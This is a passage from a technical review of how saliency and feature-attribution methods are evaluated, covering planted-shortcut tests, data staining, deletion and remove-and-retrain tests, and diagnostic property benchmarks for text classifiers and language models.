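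The mean ranks suggest that when gradient times input didn't rank the shortcut token first on BERT, it tended to rank it lower than a random ranking would. With the single-token shortcut on IMDb, the method's precision was 0.59 and the token's mean rank was 106, which means the token's average rank was about 257 when it wasn't first. Random rankings averaged 120 on the LSTM's version of these texts, so 257 is close to the bottom of the list. The same arithmetic gives 24 on SST-2 and 55 on the toxicity data, where random rankings averaged 11 and 27.

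Gradient times input apparently ranked the planted token either first or close to last, where the most negative scores are. The token's score was large in magnitude but often had the wrong sign. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of their scores would probably have raised the method's precision a great deal, and some of the L2 norm's lead may come from its scores having no sign.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT settings. This is probably because BERT rescales each token's vector before its first layer, so halving an embedding hardly changes the output. The path from zero to the embedding then adds almost no information. The rescaling would also explain the unreliable signs, because the dot product of gradient and embedding measures the slope in a direction where the output is nearly flat.

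Other baselines helped on some datasets and hurt on others. For the single-token shortcut on BERT, the mask token scored 0.99 on IMDb and the padding token 0.28, but on SST-2 the padding token did slightly better (0.79 against 0.71). Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the mask token's score on the toxicity data from 0.70 to 0.28. Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference.

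LIME's precision depended on the number of samples, particularly on longer texts. On the single-token toxicity data with BERT, it rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. Precision also depended on which token replaced the missing words. With the token-in-context shortcut on SST-2, it was 0.88 with BERT's unknown-word token and 0.62 with the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning uses the unknown-word token but never the mask. If so, there is less reason to use the mask token with a fine-tuned BERT.

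They recommend the L2 norm for anyone who uses BERT and wants to know whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. The results support this advice only for BERT, as the LSTM column shows, and each result comes from a single training run.

### Closing off other routes to the label

A planted feature can be treated as the correct explanation only if the model couldn't have reached the label some other way. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. Their network then correctly classified 97% of backgrounds with no animal in them, and they treated the background as the correct explanation.

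In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) trained a model on the same data and found that it did well on backgrounds alone and on animals alone. A map that highlights the bird may therefore be correct. They make a similar objection to Yang's (2019) *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, which compares maps between pairs of models and pairs of inputs. Under this benchmark, an object that correlates with the label should get a high score, but the model could have used the background instead.

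Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping each original label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise, then altering the input to match the new label. A model that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$. With $r = 0.5$, such a model would get at least 70 of 100 test examples right only about once in 25,000 tries, so a model with 97% accuracy is almost certainly using the alteration.

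In a text experiment, researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A Bi-LSTM with attention learned the rule with over 97% accuracy. Over 11 training runs, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received an average of 10.3% of the attention, so someone reading the attention weights would almost certainly have missed that the model was relying on them.

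They then added decoys by making the articles in one half of each review match the label and setting those in the other half to all "a" or all "the" at random. When the useful articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the decoys about 12.6%. Attention in a Bi-LSTM applies to vectors that already contain information from neighbouring words, which may be why the weight went to other words. Even so, a person who reads the weight on a word as that word's importance would be misled.

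On images, Zhou and colleagues planted watermarks, blurring and three other alterations in photographs of birds, and tested five methods on models with over 95% accuracy. Their measure was the share of the total absolute score that falls on the planted region:

$$\text{Attr}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_{i}|s_i|}$$

The score should be close to 100%, but no method achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture.

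The share of the total score that falls on the planted inputs is a much stricter measure than precision. Suppose two planted tokens score 0.30 each and every other token scores 0.03. The planted tokens rank first and second regardless of the text's length, but they have 53% of the total in a 20-token text and 9% in a 200-token text. Low shares on large images are therefore weaker evidence against a method than they seem, at least for someone who only uses the top of the ranking.

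The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence. If only positive images have a watermark, a model can classify an image as negative because the watermark is missing, and the correct explanation is the empty patch where it would have been. Zhou and colleagues allow for this by counting every region that any class's alteration could have changed. Text has no empty patch where a token might have been, so it is better to plant a different token for each class, as Bastings and colleagues did.

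### Changing only the labels, or generating the text

Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020), in *Data Staining*, change the labels of reviews but not their text. They pick two words at random, find the training reviews that contain both, and give all of these reviews whichever label is rarer among them. They continue only if the trained model follows this rule on at least 90% of the affected texts. They then check how many of the two words each method recovers on test reviews whose labels the rule changed.

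A greedy version of occlusion, which repeatedly removes the word that changes the output most, performed best on most black-box models. It usually beat LIME and SHAP, even though the rule depends on two words together. On decision trees, it did worse than both. Testing only on models simple enough to read would therefore have led to choosing the wrong method for most of the black-box models.

The model may use a different word from the one the researchers chose. If "popcorn" appears in exactly the same reviews as "cinema", a model can learn the rule from either, and a faithful method that names "popcorn" loses points. Sippy and colleagues repeat the test with new random words and average the results, so that bad luck affects all the methods alike. Averaging removes luck but not a consistent advantage, for example if one method tends to name frequent words and the model doesn't tend to use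 them.

The method also works on a transformer. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) stains a dataset of sentence pairs for RoBERTa-Large and masks the stain in 10% of the training data. The model is therefore trained on some texts with a masked stain, which removes a common complaint about methods that delete words, that they test a model on inputs unlike its training data.

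Yalcin, Fan and Liu (2021), in *Evaluating the Correctness of Explainable AI Algorithms for Classification*, generate all their data from a grammar. In their example, the grammar builds strings of eight digits out of pairs, and a string is positive if it uses one kind of pair more than twice. The string 11000000 is positive because "00" occurs three times, so the correct explanation is the last six digits. The important positions change from string to string, which stops a method from doing well by always choosing the same ones.

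They ran SHAP and LIME on a random forest, and SHAP found more of the correct symbols in every comparison, by 26% to 49% on average. Both methods did worse as the grammar gained rules, but so did the forest, and SHAP's accuracy correlated with the forest's (0.62). The grammar gives the true rule for the data, but a forest that has only partly learned that rule may be using something else, so some of SHAP's apparent errors may be correct descriptions of an imperfect model. The check that Bastings and colleagues make in step 4 would have distinguished these from real errors.

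### Faults that the user isn't looking for

In all these tests, the experimenter knows which token to look for. Engineers usually don't, so a saliency map may be much less useful to them. In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With Integrated Gradients maps, the median answer was 3 both for a normal model and for one that relied on image backgrounds. Participants rejected models with other faults, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

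The same study tested whether saliency maps reveal mislabelled training examples, and they didn't. For each method, the map of a mislabelled picture closely resembled the map from a model trained with the correct label. A network can use the same parts of a picture whether it classifies a bird as a bird or as a dog, so the maps may be accurate and still not help find wrong labels.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, focused on cues unknown to the user. They trained networks on X-rays in which a hospital tag appeared only on images of one class, and did the same with dog photographs. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

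One test used the image similarity measure SSIM to compare each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On the dog photographs, the gradient method scored 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. Integrated Gradients scored 0.79 and 0.77. These scores suggest that a highlighted tag is hardly any evidence that the network uses the tag.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, give a reason to doubt the SSIM values. They replaced the saliency map with pure noise, and the noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. Adebayo and colleagues, by contrast, report a similarity near zero for two random images. SSIM evidently depends heavily on the scale of the saliency scores and on how blank the ideal map is. A rank-based measure such as precision at $k$ would be easier to interpret.

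Cardozo and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell from a saliency map whether the network it explained relied on a planted cue. On pictures of simple shapes, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 51% when it was given noise maps. The saliency maps clearly contain information about the cue, even for some pictures where the cue is absent. But the classifier was trained on maps from 140 networks whose faults the researchers already knew, and an engineer with one suspect network has no such training set.

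In a study with 200 participants, Adebayo and colleagues (2022) told half of them about possible spurious cues. Among participants who saw SmoothGrad maps, both the informed and uninformed groups gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 out of 5, and the informed group gave the normal model the same rating. Only one method led informed participants to reject the faulty model. It tests how much a model depends on a concept that the user names in advance, and is not a saliency method.

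Saliency maps are much more reliable for testing a suspicion than for browsing in the hope of noticing something. If the engineer with the nap sentence suspects that actors' names sway the classifier, they can collect reviews with and without names and look at the maps for the class that the names should favour.

### Ground truth for language models

Tests on generative models mostly use tasks that determine which words should matter. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) releases a subject–verb agreement dataset for this purpose and covers Llama models. In "the keys to the cabinet are", for example, the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. This cue occurs naturally, but it is weaker evidence of what the model relied on than a planted token, because the model could have produced the plural verb in response to some other word in the passage.

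In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues test whether methods can find the decisive example in a prompt. Most of the examples they give the model fit more than one rule, and a single example shows which rule is meant. A faithful method should rank that example highest when the model applies the right rule. A simple method did best, and gradient-based methods generally became harder to use as the models grew. Bastings and colleagues' recommendation of the gradient for BERT may therefore not apply to large generative models.

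Attributions for free-form answers are even harder to evaluate. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls this evaluation inherently ill-posed because there is no definite ground truth for the model's internal computation. That is true of an unmodified model, but researchers who can fine-tune a model can train it to rely on inputs they choose.

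*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) studies a related problem, tracing a model's output back to training documents. It fine-tunes language models on invented facts, so the responsible documents are known. In one case, the standard score ranked a responsible document 1,499th out of 1,500 because irrelevant item names in the document received the highest token scores. Changing the quantity that the method explains and counting only the top tokens raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Saliency methods could be tested the same way by planting a rule in the model that links a word in the prompt to a word in the answer.

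A more radical option is to use a model whose whole mechanism is known. *AttributionLab* (2023), which tests methods in controllable environments, warns that a network may use features other than the ones people expect. Knowing the mechanism removes that risk. Bastings and colleagues object that results from such artificial models may not hold for real ones. The greedy method's failure on decision trees is a good example.

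Even a fully known mechanism, such as the three-word function, doesn't always determine one correct ranking. Planted tests avoid this problem when the planted token is decisive and appears only once, because occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values should then all rank it first. The beer reviews, where every article ("a" or "the") reveals the label, would be an unfair test of occlusion because it handles redundant words poorly.

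### How far the results carry

A planted test checks only the planted tokens. In the 20-token example, a method can score a perfect 1.00 while ordering the other 18 tokens at random. It could even succeed without using the model, by highlighting any unusual token, such as "#1" in the middle of a film review. The two-token datasets control for this by including some real reviews with one of the special tokens but not its partner. The token should have no effect in those reviews, so a method that still ranks it first is ranking it for being unusual.

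The model may also use only part of what the experimenter planted. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) trains networks to recognise filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on busy backgrounds, and infers from their accuracy of about 99% that they rely on the shapes. That inference is reasonable, but a network could tell a square from a circle by one corner. A map that highlights the corner would then be right but lose points for ignoring the rest of the square. Similarly, high accuracy with the ordered pair shows that the model uses the shortcut, but not that both tokens matter equally. Testing this by deleting each token in turn and rerunning the model takes little compute.

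Planted cues are probably easier to find than natural ones. Sippy and colleagues had to use two words because the methods did not differ significantly with one, and the methods that Adebayo and colleagues tested in 2022 detected a visible tag far more easily than a blurred background. A method that fails on an easy cue won't necessarily fail on a harder one, because a planted token can saturate the output and mislead the gradient method, while a subtler cue might not.

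A planted cue gives a more informative test when it closely resembles the suspected one. For the nap sentence, a close match would use short reviews, the same architecture and a token-in-context rule, in which one token signals "positive" unless a second token reverses it. The tokens can be existing words if no training review contradicts the rule. The engineer should then run the saliency method with the exact settings that produced the original map, including the baseline, the choice of logit or probability, and the way of reducing each gradient to one score. Bastings and colleagues found that any of these choices can make a good method perform poorly.

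## Deletion tests and sets of diagnostic properties

A deletion test removes the words that a saliency method ranked highest and measures how much the model's output changes. It runs on the saved classifier and the text being explained, so it needs no planted cue or new model.

Most later work uses the two measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for a benchmark of models that explain their predictions. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the text $x$, and let $r$ be the set of top-ranked tokens. Then

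$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x\setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop after deleting $r$, so high values are good. Sufficiency is the drop when only $r$ remains, so low values are good, despite the name. Suppose the classifier's score for the nap sentence falls from 0.92 to 0.55 when both instances of "great" are deleted, and is 0.90 when only those two words remain. Comprehensiveness is then 0.37 and sufficiency 0.02, which would support SHAP's ranking.

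The result depends on how many tokens the tester deletes. DeYoung and colleagues either deleted the average number of words that human annotators had marked, or deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the drops, which they called the "area over the perturbation curve" (AOPC). This average is crude on short texts. Their sentence pairs have 16 tokens on average, so 1% and 5% are both less than one token.

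The two measures can also contradict each other. With three words as inputs, the function $\min(1, x_1+x_2)+0.4\,x_3$ outputs 1.4 when all the words are present. Occlusion ranks the third word first, and Integrated Gradients ranks it last.

| Drop in output | Occlusion's ranking | Integrated Gradients' ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the top word | 0.4 | 0 |
| Delete the top two | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Keep only the top word | 1.0 | 0.4 |
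| Keep only the top two | 0 | 0.4 |

With one word, comprehensiveness favours occlusion and sufficiency favours Integrated Gradients. With two words, it is the other way round.

DeYoung and colleagues compared attention, gradients and LIME with random scores on seven datasets. The table gives the AOPC results for two of the datasets, on a model that combines BERT with an LSTM.

| Data and measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
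|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, comprehensiveness | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Film reviews, sufficiency | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| Sentence pairs, sufficiency | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The random column is needed to interpret the others. On sentence pairs, keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words.

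LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but it had an advantage because it learns its scores by deleting words and observing the output, which is nearly what the test does. One standing objection to deletion tests, listed in *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024), is that the test amounts to another saliency method, so a good score may only show similarity to it. The test would then be another measure of agreement between methods. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar case, in which a test checks whether the scores add up to the change in output, and methods with the completeness property pass automatically.

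A researcher can skip the saliency method and search directly for the words whose removal changes the output most. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) introduces several search algorithms for finding explanations. With enough computing time, a search for the highest comprehensiveness will score at least as high on that measure as any saliency method. The result may not be the best explanation if the user's question isn't about deleting words.

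### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to deletion tests is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the deleted words mattered.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the pictures was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because it had never learned to classify such pictures.

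They also built a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative about the label, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the ranking looked good. An entirely wrong ranking can therefore pass a deletion test that lacks a comparison.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) removes the same number of tokens for every method and compares the results with removing that many tokens at random. If removing a method's words causes a larger drop than removing random words, the number of gaps alone can't explain the difference. But the difference could still partly reflect how unnatural the remaining text is, which depends on the words removed. Deleting "not" from "not good" leaves normal English with the opposite meaning, while deleting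 "good" leaves a fragment.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem* argues for testing explanations on altered inputs that still resemble the training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* includes a similar requirement in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated set of changes to the input within a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. By this definition, even a large drop in a deletion test can't establish faithfulness for an ordinary classifier.

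That standard is stricter than many users need. The engineer with the nap sentence can replace "nap" with "evening" and, separately, both instances of "great" with "long". A reviewer might write either sentence, so a change in the output is evidence of how the classifier normally behaves. Finding natural replacements for half the words in a long review is harder.

### Retraining after each deletion

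Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which makes the altered inputs familiar to the model:

1. Compute a saliency map for every training and test example.
2. Replace the top 10% of features in all of them with an uninformative value, and repeat for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new models from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Compare their accuracy with that of models trained after random removal.

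Removing the features that a good method ranks highest should reduce accuracy more steeply than removing features at random. On the artificial data, ROAR identified the worst ranking, because accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were removed.

The experiment tested 18 ways of scoring pixels on three image datasets. It required training five models on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 training runs.

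The gradient method, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than random removal, at every level of removal and on every dataset. SmoothGrad did no better. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

Part of the failure seems to come from the signs of the scores. Squaring the scores of the three basic methods, which ranks pixels by absolute size, put the methods slightly ahead of random removal even without averaging. The headline result is therefore not evidence that these methods are worse than chance when absolute scores are used.

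The success of the two variants also calls for caution, because a ROAR score may reflect how smooth a map is as well as how accurate it is. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both variants remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels. A retrained network can guess a missing pixel from its neighbours but not a missing object. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, which fits this explanation.

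Retraining also means that the accuracy comes from new models trained without the removed features, while the saliency map describes the original model. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the label is lost from the data. Suppose a classifier relies on actors' names and a faithful map ranks them first. After the names are removed, a new classifier can learn from adjectives instead and be just as accurate, so the faithful map gets a poor score. Conversely, a list of words that predict the label would score well even if the original classifier did not use them.

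### Removing the redundant words too

Hooker and colleagues knew that redundant features could make a good ranking score poorly. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a saliency method correctly picks "great" and that word is masked, a retrained model can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so performance hardly falls.

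Recursive ROAR masks the top 10% of tokens, retrains the model, and computes new saliency maps on the masked texts before masking the next 10%. Once "great" is masked, a faithful method should rank "liked" highly, so the next round masks it too. On the artificial data with four redundant features, Recursive ROAR matched the correct order of removal, but plain ROAR didn't.

They summarise the result in one number. Let $p(t)$ be the performance after masking the method's top share $t$ of the tokens, and $b(t)$ the performance after masking the same share at random:

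$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(t)-p(t)\big)\,dt}{\int_0^1 \big(b(t)-b(1)\big)\,dt}$$

The score is 100% if the first deletion lowers performance to its level when everything is masked, and 0% if the method does no better than random masking. The table gives some of the average percentage scores over five training runs.

| Data | Attention, Bi-LSTM | Gradient, Bi-LSTM | Integrated Gradients, Bi-LSTM | Gradient, RoBERTa | Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa |
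|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentiment | 16 | 8 | 38 | 26 | 33 |
| Film reviews | 30 | 3 | 33 | 25 | 35 |
| Sentence pairs | 37 | 19 | −14 | 51 | 57 |
| Diabetes summaries | 67 | 57 | 11 | 58 | 26 |

Integrated Gradients was the best of these methods for sentence pairs on RoBERTa, but did worse than random masking for the same task on the Bi-LSTM. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible and that users have to measure faithfulness for their own task and model. They also found that the extra computation Integrated Gradients requires was rarely worthwhile.

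Attention was among the best methods on every dataset except short sentiment. Jain and Wallace had found that attention correlates weakly with gradients on these same datasets and Bi-LSTM design, so a low correlation was a poor predictor of the result of this test. But in Recursive ROAR, as in plain ROAR, a method scores well if it finds words that predict the label, and attention may do that without showing which words the trained model used.

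Performance sometimes rose as more tokens were masked, because the masks can leak the label. The maps explain the correct label, so they mark "bad" for masking in negative reviews. If positive reviews keep the word, a retrained model can learn to associate "bad" with positive reviews. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

Recursive ROAR requires training roughly 50 models per method and dataset, because it uses ten masking levels and five random seeds. On film reviews with RoBERTa, the experiment took 13 times as long for Integrated Gradients as for the gradient method, and Madsen and colleagues considered SHAP infeasible. Masking in steps of ten per cent is also coarse for long texts. On the diabetes data, masking ten tokens one at a time lowered RoBERTa's performance to 55%, while masking about 51 at once lowered it only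 to 65%.

The test's developers say it evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model, so it can't show whether a given saliency map of a trained model is correct.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids the repeated training by fine-tuning the model on masked texts from the start. Masked inputs are then in-distribution, so the recursive test can run on the model itself, with a check at each step that the input still resembles the training data. This is the most convincing of the remedies because it tests the same model that is used in practice. Like tying, however, it must be planned before training and can't help with an existing classifier.

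### Comparing deletion scores between models

Papers often report that one model's explanations are more faithful than another's because its deletion scores are better. Edin and colleagues found 11 studies at leading venues that compare scores across models in this way, and used four small functions to show why such comparisons can mislead. Each function takes four features, all equal to 1, and outputs 1. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC possible for each function across all rankings of the features.

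| Function | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ or } x_2)+0.3\,(x_3 \text{ or } x_4)$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $0.7\,(x_1 \text{ and } x_2)+0.3\,(x_3 \text{ and } x_4)$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The correct ranking scores 0.75 for the function in the top row and 0.90 for the one below it, which depends mostly on one feature. Interactions between features affect the score even more, enough that the worst ranking for the "and" function scores higher than the best ranking for the "or" function.

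Real classifiers differ as much. On short Yelp reviews, the highest achievable score was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for RoBERTa and poor for BERT. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by its limits:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest}}{\text{highest} - \text{lowest}}$$

Rescaling substantially changed the order of the models. On news articles, the tau between the models' comprehensiveness rankings before and after rescaling was 0.25. The rankings of saliency methods within a model changed much less, with a tau of 0.81 to 0.99 for comprehensiveness. Someone comparing two methods on one classifier can usually skip the rescaling, though Edin and colleagues warn that they tested too few settings to rule out exceptions.

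Finding the exact limits requires considering every order of deletion, so they also use a beam search, which extends only the most promising partial orders. The search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a BERT model. Short texts don't need this approximation. The seven tokens of the nap sentence can be deleted in 5,040 orders, but those orders involve only 128 different inputs, so a program can run each input once and reuse the output.

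### Deletion tests on generative language models

A generated answer has no single class probability to track, so testers must decide what counts as a change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tracks the probability of the original answer while replacing whole sentences of the prompt with end-of-sequence tokens, in order of importance. It uses Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On the 8-billion-parameter models, its graph-based method outperformed five existing methods in all 40 comparisons, across two datasets and two measures. However, the main objection to deletion tests concerns inputs like these, which have a row of end-of-sequence tokens in the middle of the prompt.

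Another approach has the model write a new answer and compares it with the old one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* uses a second model to judge whether the new text supports or contradicts the original sentence. Both of the paper's measures record how much of the original the new text preserves, so low comprehensiveness is good in this paper, the reverse of DeYoung and colleagues' convention.

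The paper finds that deletion can change the answer only so much, because a language model can write plausible text from memory. If the prompt gives a famous person's birthplace and the model also learned it in training, deleting that sentence may not change the answer. This is the same problem as with the two "greats", except that the second copy is stored in the model's weights, so deleting text from the prompt can't remove it.

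*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects an unfair comparison in a "soft" deletion test, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its saliency score. In a 20-token text, a method whose scores average 0.6 keeps about 12 tokens, while one whose scores average 0.2 keeps about four. The first method can preserve the answer better because it keeps more text, even if it ranks the tokens less accurately. The paper adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text.

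*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies comprehensiveness and sufficiency to language models from which it has removed attention layers. It deletes or keeps the top 10% to 50% of tokens, as ranked by LIME and KernelSHAP, for 200 examples per dataset. Removing layers produces a new model whose scores may have different upper and lower limits, so Edin and colleagues' warning applies to any comparison with the original.

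Shilpika and colleagues handle missing tokens without a filler when they compute their own saliency score. They average the probability of the response over every token that could stand in the gap, weighted by how likely the model considers it there:

$$\sum_{v} P(\text{response}\mid \text{prompt with } v)\; P(v\mid \text{rest of the prompt})$$

Natural prompts get most of the weight, so the objection about strange inputs largely no longer applies. But as with conditional replacement, a predictable word, such as "Francisco" after "San", looks unimportant.

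### The five properties of Atanasova and colleagues

Neely and colleagues recommended the tests of Atanasova and colleagues in place of agreement. The tests are one deletion test and four other measures.

Human agreement compares a saliency map with the words that annotators marked as reasons for the label. The measure is average precision, which is high when the marked words rank near the top. If a sentence has two marked words and they rank first and fourth, the precision at those ranks is 1/1 and 2/4, so the average is 0.75.

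Such annotations depend on the instructions annotators receive. In the sentence-pair data (e-SNLI), annotators could mark words only in the second sentence when the pair was neutral, so a map loses points for highlighting the first sentence even if the model relied on it. DeYoung and colleagues point out that annotators often mark enough evidence to justify a label but not all of it, and they paid for complete annotations on some test sets. Annotators agree fairly well (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.62 to 0.85).

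Confidence indication tests whether saliency scores can predict the model's confidence. For each token, the tester takes the difference between its score for the predicted class and its scores for the other classes. A logistic regression then predicts the model's confidence from these differences, and the measure is the average error of its predictions.

Atanasova and colleagues measure faithfulness, one of their diagnostic properties, with a deletion test. They mask tokens in steps of 10% from 0% to 100%, starting with the highest-scoring ones, and compute the area under the curve of the model's performance. A smaller area indicates greater faithfulness.

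Rationale consistency tests whether models with similar internal activations also have similar saliency maps. For each text and each pair of models with the same architecture, the tester measures the distance between the models' activations and the distance between their saliency maps, then computes Spearman's rho between the two sets of distances. Some of the models have random weights, so that the comparison includes pairs that process the text differently.

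Dataset consistency does the same for pairs of texts on one model. Texts that produce similar activations should receive similar maps.

The study covered e-SNLI, film reviews averaging 835 tokens, and tweet sentiment. For each task, it trained five copies each of a convolutional network, an LSTM and a BERT transformer. The table gives some of the averages of the five rescaled measures for the transformer, along with the unscaled deletion results.

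| Method | Average, e-SNLI | Average, film reviews | Deletion, e-SNLI (lower is better) | Deletion, film reviews (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.781 | 0.687 | 38.01 | 49.05 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.796 | 0.676 | 37.05 | 50.22 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.364 | 0.432 | 56.98 | 64.47 |
| LIME | 0.809 | 0.604 | 48.14 | 59.04 |
| Occlusion | 0.523 | 0.323 | 55.24 | 69.00 |
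| Random scores | 0.201 | 0.517 | 56.05 | 49.26 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods are best. This holds for the averages, where gradient-based methods with the L2 norm ranked first or second for almost every task and architecture.

### What the averages conceal

LIME has the highest average on e-SNLI, but gradient times input with the L2 norm scores higher on three of the five measures, and much higher on deletion. LIME's average is higher because of its leads on rationale consistency (0.52 against 0.31) and confidence indication. The lead on confidence indication is expected, because LIME computes its scores from changes in the model's confidence. A user who wants to know which words drove a prediction would choose the wrong method if they relied on the average.

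LIME scored far better than gradients in DeYoung and colleagues' deletion test on the same kind of sentence pairs. They tracked the probability of the predicted class and deleted at most half of the text, while Atanasova and colleagues tracked F1 scores until every token was deleted. The models and settings also differed, so the two studies don't show which difference reversed the ranking.

The film-review column is harder to trust. Random scores beat occlusion by 0.517 to 0.323, partly because they came close to the best deletion result and were second only to LIME on dataset consistency. No method clearly beat random deletion. Noise in the occlusion scores of long reviews might explain a result close to random, but not one so much worse. On the convolutional network, random scores had a rationale consistency of 0.43, although they can't depend on any model's reasoning. Either that figure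 is an error or the test was measuring something else, so a similar figure for a real method means little.

The five properties also differ in how well they measure faithfulness. Human agreement makes up a fifth of the average, but it measures plausibility, which, as Dembinsky and colleagues stress, need not correlate with faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues' appendix compares human agreement for trained models and models with random weights. On e-SNLI, the gradient method's agreement with annotators was 0.62 for the trained transformer and 0.26 for the random one. For the LSTM on film reviews, the figures were 0.108 and 0.106, so training had almost no effect on agreement there.

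Confidence indication helps someone decide when to distrust a prediction. But a saliency map can rank every token correctly without revealing the model's confidence, because it may show only relative importance.

A saliency method could do well on dataset consistency without using the model. For example, a method that scored each word by its frequency in English would give similar maps to texts that share many words. The test's design makes this weakness worse, because half of the text pairs are those with the most words in common.

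Rationale consistency is more relevant because it requires the maps to change when the model's internal processing does. But it uses distances between averaged activations to represent differences in reasoning, and two models can store the same information in different neurons. The random models may also account for much of the correlation. If a method merely gives different maps for trained and untrained models, the correlation can be high, but the result then shows little more than a randomisation test would.

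The deletion column is the most relevant part of the study for the engineer with the nap sentence, especially the e-SNLI figures, because the e-SNLI texts are closer to a short review than the film reviews are. Those figures favour the L2 version of gradient times input, but its scores are unsigned, so they can't show whether "nap" counted for or against "positive".

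## What to do when the tests give different verdicts

Guided Backpropagation fails one diagnostic test and does very well on others. Its saliency maps didn't change when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of an image network. But on sentence pairs with BERT, its L2 version averaged 0.782 across the five properties that Atanasova and colleagues measured, close to the best score of 0.809.

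The plain gradient scored 0.781 on the same task, almost the same as Guided Backpropagation's 0.782. This is probably because BERT has no ReLUs for Guided Backpropagation to modify, so both scores are effectively for the plain gradient.

The versions that average each token's gradient values seem to contradict this, with 0.772 for the gradient and 0.468 for Guided Backpropagation. This is probably because the software returned absolute values for the gradient, as Captum does by default, so positive and negative values cancelled only for Guided Backpropagation.

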